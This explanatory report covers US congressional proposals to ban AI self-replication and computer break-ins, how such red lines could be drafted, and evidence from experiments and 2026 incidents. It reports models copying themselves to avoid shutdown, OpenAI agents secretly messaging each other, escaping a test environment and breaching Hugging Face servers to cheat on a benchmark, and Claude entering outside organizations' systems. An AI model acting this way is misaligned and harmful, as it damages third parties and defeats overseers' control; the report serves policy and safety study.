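# Bans on Dangerous AI Behavior and Mandatory Recall in US Congressional Bills

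## What scientists asked Congress to prohibit

Since 2023, scientists, AI companies and members of the US Congress have debated whether federal law should forbid certain behavior by AI systems themselves. Examples include self-replication, in which a system makes a working copy of itself on a computer without authorization, and breaking into another computer system. Such a law would require the company behind a system that behaved this way to shut it down and take it off the market, even if nobody had meant any harm. Members of Congress have instead mostly written bills about testing, reporting and emergency shutdown powers, with only a few narrow bans.

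Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for such a law on July 25, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the subcommittee's senior Republican. Blumenthal said he wanted to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws".

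### Russell's spoken list and his written testimony

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains a spoken list of four proposed measures. People should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. No algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being, particularly one attached to nuclear weapons. Every system should have a kill switch that must be used if the system breaks into another computer or copies itself. Companies should have to recall systems that break the rules, for anything from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons.

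*AI Regulation*, the version of the text published by Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, says rule-breaking systems must be "removed from the market", where the official transcript has "recalled". The difference could matter in a statute, since removal might only end sales, while a recall usually also covers products that customers already have. Russell seems to have wanted the stronger word, since he spoke of "involuntary recall provisions" later in the hearing.

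In his spoken testimony, Russell tied the kill switch to break-ins and self-replication, and recall to rule-breaking in general. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* ties removal from the market to specific behaviors. It proposes that any system exhibiting unacceptable behavior be withdrawn immediately, possibly with fines for its provider. Russell counted self-replication and "cyberinfiltration" (break-ins) as unacceptable from the standpoint of technical safety, and defamation of real individuals as unacceptable from the standpoint of the public. Elsewhere in the testimony, he also called guidance on biological and chemical weapons unacceptable. He suggested a possible rule against divulging proprietary or secret information that had been inadvertently included in the training data. The list mixes behavior that a system can carry out unprompted, such as copying itself, with behavior that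 normally starts with a person's request, such as giving weapons advice.

The written testimony also includes what Russell called a termination obligation, which he drew from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 set of principles that he credited to the Center for AI and Digital Policy. A provider must build in a demonstrably effective way to shut the system down that also works on copies of the system and any active programs derived from it. The provider must then use it when certain conditions are detected, and Russell named self-replication as one. The clause about copies is the demanding part, because cutting power to the company's own servers does not stop a copy running on someone else's.

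Russell proposed regulating behavior because he did not think anyone could yet define a dangerous system. In nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, he wrote, the provider must show that a product meets stated safety criteria before selling it, and "If that's not possible, so be it." He conceded that nobody could write a criterion for AI that would identify only the systems that pose a risk to human existence. He also thought regulators could not prescribe an approved design, as they can for a standard nuclear plant, but could list some things that no system may do. Russell called these requirements necessary but not sufficient, since a system might satisfy all of them and still cause harm.

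Russell also expected the threat of recall to change how companies spend their money. By his figures, startups pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension, were receiving about $10 billion a month, a sum no government agency could match. Under his proposal, a company whose system broke a rule would have to keep it off the market until the company could demonstrate that the system would never do so again. The risk of going out of business would give the company a strong reason to understand its systems or redesign them. The leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House four days earlier, but Russell noted that on unacceptable behavior they had promised only to "give significant attention" to the problem.

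The incentive works only if somebody discovers the violation and acts on it. When Blumenthal asked about a duty to report incidents, Russell answered that reporting would have to come before any involuntary recall. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said that in his experience many consumers do nothing when a company recalls a product. He liked the concept but wanted "a cop on the AI beat", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript.

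At the CogX technology festival in London that September, Russell proposed immediate removal from the market and a fine of 10% of the developer's annual revenue, according to Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*. "It puts the existential risk on the company," he said. In his written submissions to the Senate, before and after the festival, he mentioned fines only as a possibility and gave no figure.

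### Red lines and proof before release

On December 6, 2023, Russell submitted a second text to the Senate, for a forum on "doomsday scenarios" in a series organized by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) mainly argued that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. He admitted that "safe" was too general and ill-defined a requirement, so he proposed that developers at least prove that a system will not replicate itself, infiltrate other computers, divulge classified information relevant to national security, or defame real people. He called these forbidden behaviors "red lines", a phrase he had already used in London. He wrote that any system that crossed one anyway should be terminated and removed from the market immediately.

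Russell's July testimony already included the idea that systems must meet basic requirements before deployment, but the only consequence he specified was withdrawal after a violation. In December he moved the burden to before deployment and tied it to named behaviors.

The severity of the rule would have depended on what a regulator accepted as proof. Russell told the July hearing that he leans toward approaches offering "mathematical guarantees rather than just best-effort guarantees". In both written submissions, he also described large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as black boxes whose inner workings are largely impossible to understand. If that was right, no developer in 2023 could have produced a mathematical proof about such a model, and a rule requiring one would have kept all these models off the market. Russell seems to have accepted that outcome. He told the senators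 that developers might say preventing these behaviors is too hard, but "This is no excuse."

Russell's comparison with nuclear power suggests a milder requirement: demonstrating a low failure rate rather than guaranteeing that an accident will never happen. He recalled that nuclear designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard later rose to a million years and then to 10 million. He did not tell Congress whether a regulator should require a guarantee or a maximum failure rate, so anyone drafting a bill would have had to choose.

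The December statement went furthest on open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Russell reasoned that removal from the market would have to cover every copy, so each copy would have to register itself and contain termination code that a regulator can activate. In July he had proposed that the provider control the off switch, but he now wanted the government to have one too, at least for downloaded copies.

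Russell's own statement gives a reason to doubt that this would work. He observed that users can very easily remove the safety training from open-source models, and a user who can do that may also be able to delete termination code. In July he had written that policing the spread of software "seems to be essentially impossible". His long-term solution was to change the hardware so that computers would run only programs that came with a checkable proof of safety. He acknowledged that this would be a huge undertaking for governments, industry and users.

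### What Marcus, Altman and Bengio proposed

Ten weeks before Russell testified, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, suggested to the same subcommittee that government should be able to recall AI products. He appeared on May 16, 2023, alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to name two or three specific rules. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript for Tech Policy Press, Marcus first asked for a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review for medicines. Second, he asked for a nimble agency that would keep monitoring products after release, "with authority to call things back". Third, he asked for money for safety research.

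Marcus did not specify what a system would have to do before the agency recalled it. He came closest to Russell's concerns when he discussed Auto-GPT, an open-source program that connected a language model to source code and the internet. He said an outside agency should need reassurance about the cybersecurity risks before anyone releases such a program. Senators then sent him written questions. Marcus (2023) repeated the FDA comparison in *Replies to Senate Queries* and asked for licensing, audits after release, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that a product is safe. Outside experts would examine the safety case. He did not mention recall again.

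Altman answered Kennedy by proposing a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. The agency would also set tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent auditors would check the results. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* gives one of his examples as a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". A model self-exfiltrates when it copies itself out of its developer's control.

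Altman's test would check whether a model could copy itself, while Russell's red line would forbid it from doing so. A model that could copy itself but never did so outside the laboratory would fail Altman's test without triggering the withdrawal that Russell described in July. If a model passed the test and copied itself a year later, Russell's rule would require its removal from the market, while under Altman's scheme the agency could choose whether to revoke its license. Altman's enthusiasm for regulation did not last. By May 2025 he was asking senators for rules that do "not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.

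Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, testified beside Russell in July. He called for licensing people and organizations, with standardized duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, and for rules that would allow independent audits and "restrict AI systems with unacceptable levels of risk". That restriction was the closest he came to a prohibition, and someone would still have to measure the risk. He was more specific about open release, saying that governments could act immediately to stop companies from publishing more large pretrained models.

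Bengio estimated that the right regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of perhaps 100, though he did not show the calculation, and he warned that bad actors would ignore the rules. Because he did not expect rules to be enough, he also asked for a large research program on safety and on defenses against rogue systems. He doubted that Congress could write every protection into a statute, because nobody yet knew what the regulations should look like in one, two or three years, whereas an agency could adjust them as it learned.

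The third witness in July, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, mainly argued for testing before release. But he expected the tests to miss things, and told Blumenthal that "we also need a mechanism for recalling things" when they do. Recall therefore had support from an AI company as well as from academics, but of the three witnesses, only Russell proposed a list of named behaviors that would by themselves force a system off the market.

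### From a proposal to a law

Testimony has no legal force, and a proposal normally becomes law only if a member of the House or Senate introduces it as a bill, with a number and a public text. The member's chamber then refers the bill to the committee that handles the subject, and most bills go no further. A bill needs only one sponsor to be introduced, so it is good evidence of what its sponsors want but only weak evidence of what Congress would accept. The Congress that heard Russell ended in January 2025, and any bill it had not passed expired then, so a member would have to reintroduce the text for it to be considered again. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

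Lawmakers publish a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing it as a bill, so there is not yet a bill for a committee to consider.

Sponsors who cannot get time for a separate debate and vote have other options. The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. Members of either chamber can also offer their text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. An idea that would never pass alone may become law this way. But the House and Senate write separate versions of the NDAA, and negotiators often drop provisions when they merge the two, so a provision in one chamber's version may not become law.

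The 2023 proposals fall into four kinds, according to what they would do. A behavioral red line forbids certain actions by an AI system itself, whatever its user intended. A use ban forbids people or agencies from using AI for a stated purpose. A licensing requirement forbids developing or selling a system without permission. A disclosure duty requires a company to report information, such as test results or a serious incident, to the government or the public.

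Suppose a company's model copies itself to a rented server during a routine programming job. Under a behavioral red line, the copying itself is the violation, and the company must shut the model down and withdraw it. A use ban probably does not apply, because the customer was using the model for ordinary programming. Under a licensing system, a regulator would check whether the company had a license for the model and followed its conditions, and might revoke the license. Under a disclosure duty alone, the company must report what happened but can keep selling the model.

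At the May hearing, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She cited the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses as too dangerous. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii replied, according to Hendrix's transcript, that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she did not see how use-based rules would deal with this. Self-replication is even harder to cover under Montgomery's approach, since it may not involve a harmful use.

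Lawmakers can combine these rules, for instance by making a red line a condition of a license. In his opening remarks at the July hearing, Blumenthal listed a combination of licensing for high-risk development, independent testing, transparency requirements and legal limits on certain uses of AI, including in nuclear warfare.

A later bill may resemble Russell's testimony without having been influenced by it. In a footnote, Russell suggested banning AI from the nuclear launch chain and called this an excellent opportunity, because both the United States and China had said that AI should not decide to launch nuclear weapons. But members of Congress had introduced the first bill against autonomous nuclear launch in April 2023, three months before he testified.

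## Defining a forbidden behavior

Russell gave the Senate a list of behaviors to forbid, but not the definitions a statute would need. "Self-replication" suggests a system copying itself onto someone else's computer without permission, but it could also describe a cloud service that starts extra copies of a model when traffic rises. A company must know in advance which of these would force its product off the market, and a regulator must be able to tell from the evidence which one happened.

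### Criteria for a red line

Russell and eight co-authors later proposed criteria in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). The paper uses surveillance to illustrate the difference between restricting an AI system's behavior and restricting how people use it. The European Union's AI Act restricts how people may use AI for video surveillance, while a behavioral red line would bar an AI system from spying on people through their webcams, even to help with a user's legitimate request.

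The co-authors wanted the forbidden behavior to be well defined and measurable. It should cause severe harm and be obviously unacceptable by social norms, and its definition should apply in the same way across contexts, countries and periods. They also wanted compliance to take serious engineering, well beyond a simple output filter that checks a model's answers and blocks the bad ones. This condition serves Russell's wider aim of making companies understand their systems. A legislator who only wanted to prevent harm would have no reason to reject a ban for being easy to comply with.

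The co-authors listed nine candidates but did not recommend that any become law, and they admitted that some did not meet the criteria. Whether advice on weapons of mass destruction is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends. Discrimination law protects different groups in different countries. Defamation law also differs between countries and has gray areas, which makes defamation a weak candidate, although Russell had included it in the list he gave the Senate in December 2023. The co-authors raised no such objection to the bans on self-replication and break-ins.

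A regulator also needs a definition precise enough to test. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil society article on the OECD.AI website, recommends identifying what is definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to shrink the gray area between them. It gives "power-seeking" as a hard case because an agent might gather more computing power just to finish a harmless task. It suggests forbidding actions that leave a system substantially more able to achieve goals in the future, but this rule might still cover an agent that installs useful software. The article considers self-replication easier to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

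A precise definition is not much use if violations go unnoticed. The World Economic Forum publication therefore called for continuous monitoring after release, with automated audits and human oversight. For self-replication, a developer could watch for large transfers of model files from its own servers, but it would be much harder to monitor a downloaded model on someone else's computer.

### A one-sentence ban on self-replication

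The simplest draft would be "No AI system may make a copy of itself." It would allow a user to download an open-weight model and copy it to a second laptop, because the user, not the model, makes the copy.

A cloud service is harder to classify. It may run one model for thousands of customers and automatically start more copies at busy times. Ordinary scheduling software usually does this, but a court could treat the software and the model as a single AI system, in which case the service would break the law every day.

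Users may want an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) to divide a job among sub-agents, which may be instances of the same model. The simple draft would also forbid this, even with the user's permission, just as it would forbid the case that worries Russell, in which an agent sends its own weights (the numbers a computer needs to run the model) to an outside server and starts a copy there.

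Adding "without human approval" would help, but the drafter would have to decide whose approval counts. A criminal could approve an agent's plan to copy itself onto a victim's computer. An agent could also rent a server with its user's credit card. The server's owner would have agreed to the rental, but the developer would never have agreed to let the weights leave its own machines. A better draft would therefore require two permissions:

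> No AI system may store or start a working copy of itself on a computer unless a person entitled to copy the model and a person in control of that computer have both authorized it in advance.

The laptop user would now comply with the rule even if she asked the model to do the copying, because she owns the laptop and the model's license lets her copy it. The cloud company can authorize extra instances on its own servers in advance. A developer can also authorize sub-agents in advance, through its terms of service, and let the user decide when to start them. The agent that sends its weights to an outside server breaks the rule because the developer never authorized the copy.

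Some gray areas remain. If a user allows 20 sub-agents and a bug starts a 21st, the agent has broken the rule, but few people would find this obviously unacceptable or want a recall. A drafter could limit the ban to copies that the operator cannot shut down. This would exclude the extra sub-agent but still cover the copy on the outside server, at least if the developer cannot reach it.

The word "itself" also needs a definition. An agent that cannot reach its weights might copy its instructions and program code to another server, then keep sending requests to the developer's model. The developer could stop this agent by closing its account, so it makes sense to define a working copy as one that includes the weights. But an agent could also train an equally capable new model without copying any weights, which the two-permission draft would not cover.

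If a firewall blocks a model's attempt to copy itself, no copy exists and nobody has broken the rule, even if the model tries again every day. The drafter could forbid attempts too, but a regulator would then have to work out from the model's records what it was trying to do.

### A ban on break-ins

A similar draft rule against computer break-ins would be "No AI system may access a computer unless a person in control of that computer has authorized the access." The obvious case to check is penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. The contract lists the computers that the testers may attack, so an AI agent that attacks only those computers complies with the rule.

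The client can give permission only for its own computers. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), from the law firm Alston & Bird, describes a security agent that has permission to look for weaknesses in a defined environment but gets around access controls and enters other companies' systems. Under the draft, this is a violation even though everyone involved had a lawful purpose. A regulator could establish the violation by comparing the agent's activity log with the list in the contract.

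Authorization is harder to judge on the web, but American courts have interpreted the word under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes two of the main rulings. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a person with access to a computer exceeds that access by obtaining information from areas that are off limits to them, but not by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorization. Drafters could borrow these distinctions to keep the ban from covering agents that only read public web pages.

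The rulings do not settle every case. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped for Amazon customers using passwords they had supplied. According to Alston & Bird, Amazon alleged that the agent continued after it expressly withdrew permission. A statute would need to specify whose permission counts when customers agree to an agent's access but the website's owner does not. If the owner's refusal were enough, any website owner could make a shopping assistant a forbidden system by objecting to it.

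### Intrusions that nobody intended

Hacking is already a crime, but a separate ban on break-ins could still fill a gap, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to people and companies and depends on their state of mind. Its main provision covers someone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and obtains information. Congress wrote these requirements with human intruders in mind.

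In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, without direct instructions from a person. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and the environment had one indirect link to the internet. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argued in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could be liable for running such a test under a clause that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Turning off the safeguards of a capable hacking model that has a route to the internet might well be reckless.

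However, recklessness in this clause applies only to the damage. A prosecutor must still show that the access was intentional, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the models to enter Hugging Face's computers. The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not fully solve this problem. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him, but the program he released was designed to spread to other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a carmaker's remote software update caused unintended damage, but the company did intend to access the cars.

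Alston & Bird distinguishes three situations by how much the human intended. If a user tells an agent to hack, the agent is a tool and the user is responsible. If a user gives a capable agent a vague goal and it breaks into a system, a court may ask whether the break-in was foreseeable. The court may also apply willful blindness, under which people cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. If the agent does something that nobody expected or authorized, criminal intent becomes much harder to prove, although earlier warnings or disabled safeguards would help the prosecution. The OpenAI case seems to fall between the last two situations, since the company wanted the models to hack but not to hack Hugging Face.

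A ruling on August 4, 2026 may leave a further gap. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity because it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" when a customer gives Perplexity's agent a task on Amazon's site. If other courts apply this reasoning to break-ins, possibly nobody would be liable, because the developer might not count as having accessed the computer and the customer might not have intended the access. But the ruling concerned an agent doing what its user had asked, so a court could treat an agent that exceeds its instructions differently. OpenAI was also running its own models, so it could not argue that a customer had accessed the computers.

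As of early August, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion, according to Cohen and colleagues. In June, President Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases that involve AI, but Alston & Bird note that the order did not expand the law.

A behavioral red line would avoid the question of intent. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. That error could be a strong defense under the CFAA, but it would be irrelevant under a red line because the models had accessed computers without the owners' permission. For a violation, Russell wanted the product withdrawn, whereas the CFAA provides for criminal penalties, damages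 and court orders against particular conduct. Withdrawal would be a severe response to a configuration error, so a drafter might reserve it for cases where the developer cannot show that it has fixed the cause.

### What would count as proof

Engineers can use fault tree analysis to estimate the nuclear accident rates that Russell cited to the Senate. They start with an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and work backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if a pump and its backup both fail, and each fails once in every 100 times that it is needed. If the failures are independent, the pump and its backup will both fail once in every 10,000 times. The plant's operator has to make this case to the regulator before the plant may run.

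This method is hard to apply to a large language model because nobody can divide the model into parts with known failure rates. The model's safeguards also may not fail independently, since a deceptive prompt that causes the model to fail may also cause a failure in a second model that checks its output.

A developer could test the whole system instead, but even a very large test would leave room for many violations. Three million test runs without a violation would support, with 95% confidence, a violation rate below about one in a million. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million tasks a day could still break the rule up to 100 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The OECD.AI article objects that people deliberately search for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, so an average error rate reveals little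 about what a determined attacker can achieve.

The article argues that developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. One reason is that nobody understands well enough how the models work. The other is that a better understanding would probably show that the models do cross the line, because developers train them to imitate people, and people try to preserve themselves. The article concludes that developers who cannot show that their systems will comply should redesign them. It also argues that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, not on what companies can currently achieve.

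This is a coherent position, but like a requirement for mathematical proof, it would keep most language models off the market. The World Economic Forum piece was less strict, calling formal proof the "gold standard" but accepting that other approaches are possible. It also recommended built-in safeguards, such as automatic shutdown, in case the safety argument was wrong.

### From Beijing to the Athens Roundtable

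Scientists from China and the West had proposed red lines together a year before the World Economic Forum article, at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing that was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their statement covers self-replication, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account published by the research organization FAR.AI. That response is some evidence that the idea was not only a Western one, though it did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

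IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that an AI system should not "be able to copy or improve itself" unless a person explicitly approves and helps. This wording would cause trouble in a statute. The words "be able to" target a capability rather than behavior, as Altman's proposed test does. Requiring help as well as approval could rule out sub-agents that an agent starts by itself with its user's permission. The statement also covers the creation of new AI systems with similar or greater abilities. That would include an agent that trains an equally capable model instead of copying itself, but a regulator would then have to measure and compare abilities.

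The cyberattack line, by contrast, may be too narrow. It covers only autonomous attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, so an agent that broke into a hospital's network but only looked around might not cross it. The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, but they were more flexible about what counts as proof than Russell had been in the Senate. They would accept rigorous testing as well as quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* added that developers must make this case to the authorities in their own country.

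The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil society campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its signatories include Russell, Bengio and Marcus. The organizers give examples of possible red lines, such as a ban on systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", but do not endorse any specific one. They leave the definitions, the hardest part of the work, to scientists and diplomats, which probably made it easier to collect signatures. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the secretary-general was still discussing what "any future agreement" should contain, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

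In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible definitions at the Athens Roundtable, which met in London that year. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records ideas that gained notable support, though not full consensus. Participants named self-replication as an unacceptable risk and discussed controls that would apply before it happened. They considered denying advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on, and to large financial or cloud computing services.

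A company could check its compliance with such a rule before release by looking at what a model has permission to access, without predicting its behavior. But the rule would also ban ordinary products, such as an agent that manages a customer's cloud servers. Participants doubted that the rule would stop a capable model, which might find a security hole or persuade a person to get access for it.

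The participants also discussed limits on self-improvement and pointed out that companies already use AI to improve AI. Since this improvement is already happening and is a matter of degree, any threshold would be arbitrary and open to dispute. Whether an unauthorized copy exists on an outside server is a yes-or-no question, which is a good reason to separate copying from improvement. The Beijing statement and the Global Call both put them in the same sentence.

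### Doubts about clear and enforceable lines

Marcus signed the Global Call, although he explained in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse its claim that AI could "soon" far surpass human capabilities. One skeptical reader, in an unsigned comment under his post, suspected that it would be hard to write useful red lines that are clear and enforceable without also excluding good uses of AI, such as self-driving cars. Another asked where the draft was and took its absence as a sign that the task was impossible.

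In the discussion, one reader proposed barring AI agents from any situation with serious or irreparable consequences unless a human supervised the step from decision to action. Another asked how this would apply to a self-driving car, which makes such decisions more or less continuously. The first reader conceded that an exception might be justified if the cars had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, which turned the red line into a question of weighing risks and benefits.

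A narrower rule works better. The two-permission draft gives sensible results for the laptop, the cloud service, the permitted sub-agents and the outside server, and its remaining gray areas are small enough for a regulator to settle. The OECD.AI article makes a similar argument by contrasting self-replication with power-seeking. A commenter on Marcus's post accepted that a ban on self-replication might work, but expected such bans to cover only a small part of the total risk. This seems right, because the behaviors that are easiest to define are not necessarily the most harmful.

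Enforcement is the more serious difficulty. Many participants at the Athens Roundtable warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means of verification, and there was strong consensus for mandatory independent testing before release. They also expected governments and companies to claim national security exemptions, which would especially weaken a ban on break-ins, since military and intelligence agencies have reasons to want AI systems that can hack. They noted that a model may behave well during a test while pursuing other goals. The Future Society warns that current monitoring tools may not detect a violation in that case.

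## Evidence on self-replication and break-ins

AI systems have copied themselves and broken into other computers, the two things Russell most wanted to forbid, but the evidence for copying is weaker. Researchers have seen models copy themselves in laboratory experiments, usually after telling them to. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models, while being tested, had broken into the computers of real organizations unconnected to the tests.

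### Copying on instruction

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) that two open-weight models could copy themselves. They tested versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with about 70 billion parameters. They chose open-weight models because an agent built on a commercial model cannot reach the weights to copy them. They connected each model to a program that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself on that machine, and did not intervene further. A trial succeeded only if a separate copy was running at the end and could do everything the original could. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

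Neither model ever refused the instruction. In three trials Llama failed to work out how to make a copy, and one system failed because it shut down its own language model while trying to fix a fault.

In March 2025, the group published a larger experiment, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which gave 32 models ten trials each. The copy now had to run in a separate virtual machine, and the researchers deliberately left out some of the software it needed. Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in seven trials. One model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three.

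Models that scored higher on a general benchmark tended to copy themselves more often (correlation 0.69). All 32 models were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so a current model that can access its own weights would probably succeed more often.

None of these trials would break a rule against unauthorized copying, because the researchers controlled both machines, supplied the login and asked for the copy. Like the test Altman proposed, the trials measured what the models were able to do.

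### Copying that nobody requested

The 2025 paper also includes a scenario closer to Russell's concern. The researchers gave a system an unrelated task in an environment that contained signs of a coming shutdown, but did not tell it to copy itself. Pan and colleagues report cases in which the system noticed the signs and copied itself to another machine so that it could continue. These cases show that unprompted copying is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers built the scenario around a shutdown.

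In other experiments, people gave the system the goal of avoiding shutdown. In the 2024 study's scenario, a bad actor adds code that orders the system to replicate when someone tries to stop it. The copy survived the shutdown only because the system followed that order. In a similar 2025 experiment, researchers instructed the system to avoid termination.

A model that can copy itself may never do so, either because it has no reason to or because it cannot access its weights. But even an agent with no wish to survive might start a copy on another computer to help it finish a difficult task. The break-ins of 2026 show that agents will take drastic unauthorized steps to finish such tasks.

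The most detailed accounts of those break-ins contain no sign that model weights were copied. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that Claude, the company's model, did not exfiltrate itself in any of the three incidents. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach describes agents taking credentials, code and data. The agents also installed software to control Hugging Face's servers remotely, but the models kept running on OpenAI's computers. The breach therefore did not involve self-replication under a definition that requires a working copy to include the weights.

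### The Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and only a small number of its staff used. Some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with safeguards.

The trouble had started two months earlier, according to the technical report OpenAI published after its investigation. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant to provide software packages. By May 26, some had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The server failed on July 4,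 and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

The next day, agents got back on the internet, this time through a flaw nobody had known about. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. On July 10, one agent found 14 working access tokens, which function like passwords, in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

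Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and reported it to law enforcement. They found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. When they tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked them, so they used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

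On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, after an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems, OpenAI began the investigation that led to its own models. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs that day and disclosed the incident on July 21.

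By July 23, OpenAI had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down, but it found another version and shut that down on July 29. OpenAI needed nine days to stop every version of a model that few people used and that ran on OpenAI's own computers. Russell's termination obligation would also cover copies on other people's computers, and those copies would be much harder to find.

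In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The technical report supports the view that the models were trying to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from this group. OpenAI also found that similar cheating had earned the models rewards during training, which would have encouraged more of it.

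Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) likewise describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days.

OpenAI called the breach an "outlier scenario" that depended on a rare combination of events. That is hard to accept because, by OpenAI's own timeline, agents had been getting around the same restrictions since May. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring of the models' written reasoning and actions, which it estimates would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

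### Disclosures from Anthropic, Britain and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins.

In all six runs, Claude's exercise was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The unintended internet connection came from a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Anthropic had told Claude the environment was a simulation, so Claude had some reason to think everything it found was part of the exercise.

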